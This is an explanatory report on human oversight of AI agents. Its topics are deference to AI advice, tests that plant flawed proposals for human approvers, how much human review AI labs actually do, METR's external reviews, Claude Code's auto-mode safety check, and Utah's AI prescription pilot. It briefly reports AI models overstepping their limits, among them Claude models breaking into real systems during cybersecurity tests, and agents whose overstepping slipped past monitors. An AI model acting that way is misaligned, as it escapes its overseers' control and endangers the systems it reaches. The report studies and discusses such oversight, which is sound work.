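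People who don't defer to AI can make things worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Critics conclude that if an AI consistently beats human judgment at a task, adding a human reviewer introduces "noise rather than signal". The law may also discourage disagreement, because doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

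An officer who always defers to the AI has no effect on any decision, even if he forms his own view each time. He can defend his decision to trust the AI by pointing to its record, but that decision was about the AI's general reliability, and he could have made it once, months earlier. If his company announces that a person examined this model and judged it safe, it overstates what he did. The EU court's ruling on credit scores rests on similar reasoning.

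A person's judgment is more valuable when it rests on better evidence, and most valuable when that evidence didn't come from the AI. If rerunning the test makes an officer right 99 percent of the time, he will be right in about 84 percent of his disagreements with the AI, so he should overrule it when they disagree.

The argument for deference also holds only when there is a right answer. Whether to weight farms equally or by production depends partly on whether the board cares more about the typical member or about total output. An AI can't be right 95 percent of the time about that, although it might predict what the board would choose if asked. An analyst who defers on such a choice gains no accuracy, and the choice then reflects preferences the AI picked up in training, or a coin flip in Anthropic's trial, instead of the preferences of the people entitled to make it.

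### What can the person change?

People who defer to an AI had some power to do otherwise, and how much depends on how the process works. Chiodo and colleagues, who used a route planner to illustrate three kinds of human involvement, define those kinds mathematically using an oracle machine, a program that can pause and consult an outside source. Here, the outside source is the person. In the table, T is the program, x is its input, and f is how the person responds.

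| Arrangement | Result | What the person can change | Example for a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | T(x), or nothing | Whether the result takes effect | The officer approves or blocks the release the agents propose |
| Endpoint action | f(T(x)) | The final answer, given what the program has prepared | The officer chooses between a full, limited or delayed release |
| Involved interaction | Depends on f's answers to several questions along the way | The steps that lead to the answer as well | The officer adds a threat, orders a new test and rules on unclear transcripts |

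For the last two arrangements, a consultation counts only if the person's answer can change the result. Suppose an agent asks an officer for ten comments on a draft but would rate the risk "low" whatever he wrote. Under this definition, the officer has done only trivial monitoring, even if he could have stopped the process, because stopping it doesn't count as changing its result.

In an endpoint action, a person makes only the final choice and has one chance to make up for the program's mistakes. A company that uses its officer this way therefore needs someone more capable than if the officer could correct the program as it runs. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where safety matters, partly because it gives people more chances to notice a problem before the program finishes.

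The experiments suggest that involving people more isn't enough to ensure they reach their own judgment. Anthropic's analysts worked closely with the agent and could have changed any of the choices. The participants in the heart-sound study gave the final classification themselves. Both groups had more control over the result than an officer who can only approve or block a release, yet both often repeated what the AI had suggested. The formal definitions describe what a person's answers could change, which corresponds to formal authority, but real authority depends on whether the person would ever answer differently from the AI.

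Extra contact with an agent can also make people less likely to reach their own judgment. Each exchange lets the person correct the agent, but the agent may also suggest an answer before the person has thought about the question.

### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm by making people feel safe. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise his work, he distinguished rules that restrict fully automated decisions, rules that stress human discretion, and rules that require meaningful human input. He argued that these rules generally fail to fix the basic flaws in controversial algorithms, and that they make the algorithms look legitimate and shield the agencies that use them and the companies that sell them from accountability.

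The American sentencing software fits his description. Having a judge treat its scores as advice helped make it acceptable in Wisconsin but didn't fix its flaws. Chiodo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that keeping a human involved makes people more willing to use AI but may reduce accuracy.

A human approval rule for AI models could have the same effect. Suppose a regulator would normally require proof that a developer's AI agents can assess risk reliably, but waives it because an officer signs every assessment. If the officer nearly always agrees with the agents, the public has lost a useful test and gained very little. Legislators might also feel less need to act on a danger if a responsible person appears to be watching it.

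Green's criticism is strongest against rules that assume human review works. It is weaker against a rule that requires a company to prove that it does. Neely recommends such a rule and writes that a review step nobody has tested is only a formality.

### Planting flawed proposals

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test approvers by occasionally having an AI agent submit a deliberately flawed proposal for a decision that only people may make, such as weakening the monitoring of other agents. The company would then report how many of these proposals the approvers rejected. A low rejection rate would suggest that they were approving whatever the agents submitted.

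This test closely matches the definition of nominal approval, because it checks whether the approval changes when the content of the work does. But the company would also have to count how often approvers reject sound proposals, since someone who rejected everything would catch every flaw. Suppose one officer approves 95 percent of sound proposals and 90 percent of flawed ones, while another approves 90 percent of sound proposals and 30 percent of flawed ones. The gap is 5 points for the first officer and 60 for the second, so the second is much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

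American regulators already require tests like this elsewhere. Airport X-rays, for example, include fake weapons to measure how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process patients' samples together with test samples whose true results they don't know, or face sanctions. The laboratory test covers the whole process, including equipment and staff. It therefore resembles another proposal by Pistillo and colleagues, to plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

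Airport screeners examine bags all day, but a company approves major releases only a few times a year. If an officer rejected six of ten flawed proposals, his true rejection rate for such proposals could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. Narrowing that range to 50 to 70 percent would take about 100 flawed proposals. A company could reach that number sooner by testing smaller decisions, reusing old cases or combining results from several officers.

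The people who read flagged transcripts would be easier to test. At Anthropic they review about 50 a week, so replacing one in 20 with a planted case would give about 130 tests a year. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

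Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how many real problems reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A high score would therefore be only weak evidence that review works, while a low score would be fairly strong evidence that it doesn't.

### When neither option is wrong

Testing experts with planted flaws can't reveal the kind of deference that Anthropic found. The analysts who followed the agent chose defensible options, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that counts missed errors.

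A company could adapt the design of the trial instead. It might take a past release and write two honest versions of the assessment from the same evidence, explaining the strange transcripts as confusion in one and as deception in the other. The company would assign the versions to approvers at random and compare their decisions. If 80 percent of those who read the confusion version approved the release, and 30 percent of those who read the deception version did, the framing would have changed the approval rate by 50 percentage points. The company would need quite a few approvers, and might have to borrow some from other companies or a regulator.

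Asking approvers how much the AI influenced them would be easier but much less informative. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts didn't mention the agent in their explanations. The data scientist Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully show its influence.

The company could also record an approver's opinion before and after he reads the agents' summary. Answering first didn't make the heart-sound participants more accurate, but it showed the researchers that people were abandoning correct answers. Opinions also change without a summary, and Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, caution against treating scientists' evaluations of research ideas as fixed. The company would therefore need to compare its approvers with others who gave two opinions without reading the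 summary.

### Helping approvers judge for themselves

Herdagdelen and colleagues recommend that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the person's opinion before giving their own. The heart-sound study is discouraging for the second idea, though its task had right answers and its participants saw no arguments. The trial did not test the first idea, because nobody in it received the strongest case for both sides. But it does suggest that the idea is feasible, since the same model persuaded analysts of either option, depending on the coin flip, and so can evidently make a good case for both.

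An agent asked to argue both cases may argue half-heartedly for one if it prefers the other. A company could give each side to a separate agent that doesn't see the other's instructions. For everyday work, Turner suggests a simpler method, giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he also wants to be able to explain how his conclusions would change under the alternatives. For a release officer, that might mean knowing which two or three choices would turn a "low" risk into an unacceptable one.

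Approvers also need evidence that is independent of the agents' own account. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives two examples. Someone who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened, and whether the results can be reproduced. If the agent reviews the literature instead, they need to check whether it missed conflicting evidence.

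Access to the evidence isn't enough, however. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and Anthropic's analysts had all the cooperative's data, but neither group had a reading of that evidence from someone the AI hadn't influenced. A colleague could provide one by examining the raw transcripts without seeing the agents' summary. A second copy of the same model would tend to make the same choices, so it probably couldn't provide an independent reading.

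Organisations can do some checks better than individuals can. A doctor who sees a few odd results may blame herself, but a hospital or developer that compares thousands of results can notice that the system has changed. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest sharing accountability with these organisations. They also point out that people need to decide what counts as successful oversight. It could mean that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or only that they do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the stricter first test in the first block, when the AI was good, and the easier second test in the later blocks, when the AI was bad.

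All this takes time, and a company that demanded independent judgment on every choice would lose most of the benefit of using agents. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues want teams to identify which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for those. Teams could sometimes make these decisions before the agent starts work. The cooperative's board never specified how to measure productivity. If it had chosen between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost at the outset, the agent could not have made that choice for it.

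## How much research work do human-approval rules create?

An officer who hires two engineers to rerun a virology test gives people work that AI agents would otherwise have done. This is the reinstatement effect on a small scale, and approval rules could in principle create a lot of such work. The amount depends on what the rules require people to do and how much of the research AI has already taken over.

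### Who does the work now

In their report on what they call "handoff", Pistillo and colleagues look separately at how far AI companies let agents do research, review it and make the decisions. Agents now do most of the research itself. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was just over 80 percent in May and in the low single digits before February 2025. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

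Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how companies divide their computing power. It uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the second-highest level, where agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct them and approve the results. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was at this level or the one below, where agents do large pieces under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

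When agents lead a safety project, there can be little research left for people to do. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents hadn't solved the problem for practical purposes, but someone asked to approve their findings would have taken no part in producing them.

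People review very little of what agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million. At five minutes each, reading those 50 would take one person a little over four hours. OpenAI's reporting from March implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

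Nobody has published a comparable percentage for decisions. Under the definition of "leads", people still approve the results, so the rise to 26 percent doesn't support Pistillo and colleagues' suggestion, in their summary, that companies are handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Later in the report, they say that companies have handed over decision-making least and that people still set the broad direction.

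The 50 transcripts include only those that reach people through the safety monitors. Researchers also read their own agents' output, engineers look at code, and testers read evaluation transcripts, but companies don't report those hours. The 26 percent is an average for AI development in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower, and agents could lead every task in whole lines of research.

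The figures also don't show why people still do the remaining work. A rule may reserve a task for them, agents may do it badly, or nobody may have automated it yet. An approval rule creates only the work that would disappear if the company dropped the rule and changed nothing else.

### Five kinds of work behind an approval

A rule that a person must approve each release can create several kinds of work. Some of it is research, meaning that it aims to discover something new about the model or the methods of testing it.

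| Work | Example | Is it research? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | An officer reads the assessment and approves it | No |
| Checking claims | An engineer reruns a virology test, or compares a reported score with the log | Yes for the rerun; comparing scores is closer to bookkeeping |
| Making evidence understandable | A team turns thousands of agent transcripts into something the officer can follow | Partly |
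| Deliberating over values | A panel decides how many blocked requests are worth accepting to prevent one attack | Mostly not |
| Outside review | An independent group tests whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Yes, if the group analyses the evidence itself |

Whoever makes the evidence understandable has to know it well enough to decide what the officer can safely do without. At Anthropic, AI filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before they reach human reviewers. Research is needed to establish whether such summaries preserve the one odd remark that should worry a reader. Even the people who direct the agents can lose track. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

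Preparing evidence for someone else can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a contractor's misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. The company had found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the missed set in August while assembling material to share with METR for outside review.

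Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. So the demand for outside review led people to discover a gap, but AI did most of the reading needed to fill it.

Deliberation takes few hours. A panel of 12 people meeting for two eight-hour days would spend 192 hours on a question about acceptable risk. Researchers might have to prepare the question, for example by estimating how many attacks a stricter filter would prevent, but AI could do much of that. The panel's own work is governance rather than research. Judging the unclear transcripts is an exception, because a person deciding whether a model was confused or deceptive interprets evidence and applies values at the same time.

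### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 are a good example of outside review that counts as research, though some went much deeper than others.

In March METR (2026) published a review of two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR had the unredacted text. For this review, Anthropic shared five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, also drew on some of the non-public material from the sabotage review.

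In its May review, METR found a mistake that an officer reading only the report could not have seen. Anthropic's summary of its survey of 16 staff counted one person's skipped question as a no, and one response was 6 percent of the sample. METR also criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, drawing on its earlier research into how badly people estimate such things. It added that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it fully, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

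METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but evidence had appeared since, including results from its own tests of the model. A reviewer with only the report might therefore have rejected a true conclusion. Simply trusting the conclusion would also have been a mistake, because the reviewer would have missed the weak argument for it. METR avoided both errors because it had run its own experiments.

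The October review of the chapter on misaligned models was much smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described the result as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

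METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which names four contributors. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the estimate required judgment as well as data.

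If four people had worked full-time for those 11 weeks, the assessment would have taken 1,760 hours, or about one person's working year. This is a rough estimate, because the contributors may have worked part-time and colleagues may have helped. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

The public can't retrace most of this work because Anthropic redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what the independent researchers concluded but have to trust them about much of the reasoning.

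In mid-October 2026, while METR was still working on this assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun letting outsiders work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" but can't publish everything relevant, so it is giving evaluators deep access and asking them to report what they find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the first group, six METR staff with Anthropic equipment and desks. Six people working full-time for a year would contribute 10,800 hours at 1,800 hours each, though neither Anthropic nor METR has promised that much.

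Accountability has clearly created some research work for humans here, but no approval law required Anthropic to invite these reviewers. METR does research, but it approves nothing and doesn't have to answer for the release. That responsibility falls to the executives, who don't have to do any research to meet it.

A weaker review requirement could create almost no human work. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August risk report before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an instance of Mythos 5 searched the company's internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. It finished in 24 minutes, and it began its review by acknowledging the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing Anthropic's work. Such a review might satisfy a rule that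 didn't specify who should do the review or how independent they must be.

### From a fraction of a job to a small team

The amount of work a rule creates depends heavily on its wording. Suppose a company releases 12 models a year, each with a safety assessment containing 40 claims. An officer needs 10 hours to read and sign an assessment. Properly verifying one claim takes 20 hours, long enough to rerun a test or go back to the raw transcripts. These numbers are illustrative, and the time needed to verify real claims would vary enormously. Checking a reported score might take minutes, while verifying that a model has no hidden goals might be impossible.

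If R is the number of releases, S the hours to read and sign each assessment, n the number of claims in it, f the fraction of claims that people verify and v the hours per claim, the human work in a year is

R × (S + f × n × v).

Signing alone takes 12 × 10 = 120 hours. Verifying a tenth of the claims adds 12 × 4 × 20 = 960 hours, for a total of 1,080. Verifying all of them brings the total to 9,720. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the same formal duty to approve releases could require 0.07, 0.6 or 5.4 full-time employees.

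AI can change every input except perhaps the officer's reading speed. The table uses 10 hours for reading and signing throughout, which is too low for the cases with 400 claims because it leaves the officer only a minute and a half per claim.

| Case | Claims per release | Share people verify | Hours per claim | Hours a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 40 | None | – | 120 | 0.07 |
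| People verify a tenth | 40 | 10% | 20 | 1,080 | 0.6 |
| People verify everything | 40 | 100% | 20 | 9,720 | 5.4 |
| AI verifies, people recheck a few | 40 | 5% | 20 | 600 | 0.3 |
| AI makes checking ten times faster | 40 | 100% | 2 | 1,080 | 0.6 |
| AI writes ten times as many claims | 400 | 100% | 20 | 96,120 | 53.4 |
| More claims and faster checking | 400 | 100% | 2 | 9,720 | 5.4 |
| More claims, same four checks | 400 | 1% | 20 | 1,080 | 0.6 |

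If AI does all the verification, the work falls to the 120 hours of reading and signing. If people also recheck 5 percent of the claims to test the AI's verification, the work takes 600 hours. That is only a third of a job, even though the company could truthfully say that every claim had been verified and that people had tested the verifier.

Multiplying the claims increases the human work, but only if the rule sets the share that people must verify. An AI that can run ten times as many tests can easily produce an assessment with ten times as many claims. Verifying every claim would then take 53 people instead of five, unless AI also made each check faster. If the rule instead required four checks per release, the work would still take 0.6 people, but the share of the assessment that anyone had checked would fall from a tenth to a hundredth.

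Something similar has already happened with code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity. But if an engineer's daily code took an hour to review in 2024, a day's code would now take eight hours to review at the same speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

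The workload for flagged transcripts varies just as widely. At five minutes each, reading 50 a week takes about 217 hours a year, or an eighth of a full-time job. Reading all 100,000 each week would take about 433,000 hours a year, or 240 full-time people. Long agent transcripts could well take more than five minutes each, which would raise both figures.

Reading so few flags also leaves a company unprepared for emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to read them, though a company would presumably find more readers. Emergencies also require quick decisions. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If only people may decide whether to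 stop a run, someone has to be available at all times, which takes 8,760 hours a year, or almost five full-time people. That is nearly as much labour as verifying every claim in the hypothetical case, though most of those hours would be spent waiting.

Having people verify a random tenth of the claims would do little to correct any particular assessment, but it would gradually show how often the agents were wrong. If each claim is 98 percent likely to be right, the whole assessment probably contains at least one false claim, but there is only an 8 percent chance that the four claims people check include one (1 − 0.98^4). Over a year they would check 48 claims and have a 62 percent chance of finding an error. Checking the riskiest claims instead would probably catch more serious errors, but it would give a less reliable estimate of the overall error rate.

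Most of the 9,600 hours spent verifying every claim would be research, because a rerun test can produce an unexpected result, but none of the 120 hours spent signing would be. A company that only wanted to comply would do the least work the rule allowed, particularly if the officer had little to gain from checking.

### Who answers for a scientific paper?

Some scientific journals already require a person to be responsible for research that AI can help produce. In January 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* ruled this out because an author must be accountable for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, adopted a similar position that year, reasoning that chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

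The committee's rules require an author to have done some of the work as well as accept responsibility for it. An author must have contributed substantially to the research and helped to write or critically revise the paper, and must also approve the final version and agree to answer for all of it. Supervising the research group isn't enough. Unlike a minister answering for her civil servants' forecasts, a professor can't be the author of a study she had no part in.

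But journals mostly rely on authors to report their contributions truthfully. Long before AI could write papers, senior scientists put their names on ones they had barely worked on. An author can now ask an agent to analyse the data and draft the text, then make a few revisions and declare a substantial contribution. Whether that declaration is true depends on what "substantial" means, and an editor who sees only the finished paper can't easily check it.

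In 2023 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal, adopted a policy that AI tools can't be authors and that each human author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced. Even so, arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI.

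If the average paper still took as much human work as it did two years earlier, people would have had to put in about twice as many hours. That seems unlikely, so the human work per paper has probably fallen, even though a person is still responsible for each one. Like a required signature on a release, authorship guarantees that a person is named, but that person can do less of the work without breaking the rule.

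The numbers don't prove this. Submissions to arXiv were growing long before chatbots, and some of the recent increase may come from new submitters, or from researchers who used to struggle to write in English and now get help. A thin paper may also have been written entirely by a person. The doubling can't show that the rule is useless either, because nobody knows how many more papers would have appeared if AI systems could submit under their own names. Authors who expect colleagues to blame them for mistakes may still check more than they otherwise would.

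Some of the extra work fell on the moderators, who hadn't signed anything. Many were volunteers, and they had to sort through twice as many submissions. Approval rules at AI companies could shift work in the same way if executives signed long assessments written by agents and left outside evaluators or regulators to find the errors.

The cap limits how many papers a person can submit, but it doesn't require anyone to spend longer on each. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. A similar cap on approvals would have stopped the mortgage employee from signing 10,000 documents a month. It would do little at a company with 12 releases a year, where the officer already has a month for each.

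That difference in scale makes real checking much more practical for releases than for papers. At 20 hours each, checking every paper submitted to arXiv at September's rate would take about 5,400 full-time people, while checking every claim in the hypothetical company's 12 assessments would take about five. A company with enough money to train the models can afford to hire that many.

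## Could the rules be dropped as AI improves?

Five full-time checkers cost a frontier developer very little money, but waiting for them takes time, which becomes more valuable as the work around them speeds up. Companies therefore have a growing reason to remove human steps, even if the arguments for keeping them remain just as strong.

### When people set the pace

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. Pistillo and colleagues apply this reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, to AI research. If people do a share h of a process and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

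1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

Suppose a model takes 100 days to develop, and human reviews and approvals take up 10 of them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, those 10 days would remain, so development could be at most ten times faster.

| Speed of the other work | Days with human steps | Days without them | Speedup from dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 9 | 2.1 times |
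| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12 times |
| Instant | 10 | 0 | No limit |

Dropping the human steps always saves 10 days. At first that is a tenth of the schedule, which a company might not think worth the risk, but once the other work is 100 times faster, those 10 days are nearly all of it.

The formula assumes that all other work stops while people do their part. An officer who reads an assessment while agents start on the next model delays the release but not the research. If he spends 10 hours on one assessment a month, that is less than 2 percent of the month. An engineer who has to approve every command an agent runs may interrupt it dozens of times a day, so companies have more reason to remove her approvals than the officer's review.

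Anthropic's economists measured some of this waiting in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Waits for human input take up around 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions, so a session would finish in about a fifth of the time if those waits vanished and nothing else changed. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*).

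But idle agents may not matter much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Someone who attends to five sessions in turn could do useful work all day while each session waits 80 percent of the time. "Human input" also includes new instructions and answers to questions, so approvals cause only part of the wait.

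A delay hurts a developer more when it has rivals. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the harm is greatest when developers expect an early lead to become permanent because each model helps build the next. If the rest of the work is 10 times faster, a developer that keeps its human steps completes about 19 rounds of development a year, while a rival without them completes about 40. If both keep the steps, neither falls behind, so a rule that binds every developer is easier to sustain than one company's promise. Some employees would welcome the delay. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier developers signed a statement calling for the industry to pace its progress.

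### The approvals that Claude Code dropped

Anthropic has already removed many human approvals from Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users accepted 93 percent of the requests anyway, and that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), says Anthropic also made the change because users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

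The check allows routine actions such as reading files. A fast filter screens the rest, and a slower model evaluates anything the filter flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway their decisions. In Anthropic's first tests, the check blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Auto mode therefore still depends on a person's authority, because the check has to determine what the user allowed.

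Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

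Keeping human approval as a second layer would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run without interruption. But many real users had stopped reviewing commands too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by August users were accepting 97 percent of requests. They rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, however. Some of those users may have changed their minds, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to one plan than to a long series of commands.

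Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Human approval of ordinary commands existed mainly to catch mistakes, so a check that catches more of them is a good replacement. But if a company requires an officer's approval so that someone is accountable for a release, evidence that software catches more errors isn't enough to decide whether to drop that requirement.

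### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is relaxing human approval in a field where the law has traditionally required a licensed person. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

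In the first stage, the doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, she can only correct it afterward. In the third, no doctor sees most of the prescriptions, though the sample may show that the AI has become less reliable.

The growing number of cases is some reason to relax oversight. If doctors find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 percent. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the doctors notice mistakes and that later patients resemble earlier ones. Rare problems are also hard to find with a weekly sample. If a doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week, a fault affecting one patient in 1,000 would turn up in the sample only about once a year.

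*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year. This gives officials a chance to review the results before continuing. Utah is already trying other uses without waiting for those results. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state also added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

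### Is the requirement permanent?

Engin and colleagues defend a core of public decisions that should not be delegated to AI. They base this core on authorisation rather than skill, so neither a good track record nor further improvement in AI would justify delegating any of it. They think only institutions designed to keep people in the decision can resist the growing pressure to delegate.

Zhu and colleagues leave more room for change. They write that future institutions may allocate responsibilities differently, and they avoid assuming "permanent human authority over every AI activity". They think people would still have reasons to understand what AI does, such as to satisfy their curiosity or work out what they want. They also suggest, as a possibility rather than a forecast, that institutions could pay people to make AI's discoveries understandable even if this didn't improve the results.

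Both sides can agree that greater skill alone doesn't give an AI the right to decide, but they disagree about whether people could give it that right. If the right comes from laws and institutions, it doesn't depend on skill, but people can change who holds it by changing those institutions. Legislatures have moved decisions about interest rates from elected ministers to independent central banks, for example. But central bankers are people whom a parliament can question, so the precedent only partly supports giving authority to AI. Legal personhood for AI would be a much bigger change.

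Engin and colleagues don't want a person in every decision, either. They discuss online content moderation, where removing one post rarely matters much but millions of removals can narrow public debate. They ask for an institution that continuously monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, so that someone is accountable for the pattern without anyone having to approve each removal.

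They also warn that decisions made now can close off choices for people later. This is a good reason to be cautious about dropping approvals, even for someone who doesn't think the rules should be permanent. If a developer stops asking people to approve its agents' work, the reviewers will find other jobs and the agents may adopt methods nobody can follow. If a later board wanted to bring back human approval, there might be nobody able to give it.

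### Answering for a system instead of each case

Financial regulators already have to consider decisions too numerous for people to approve. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop.

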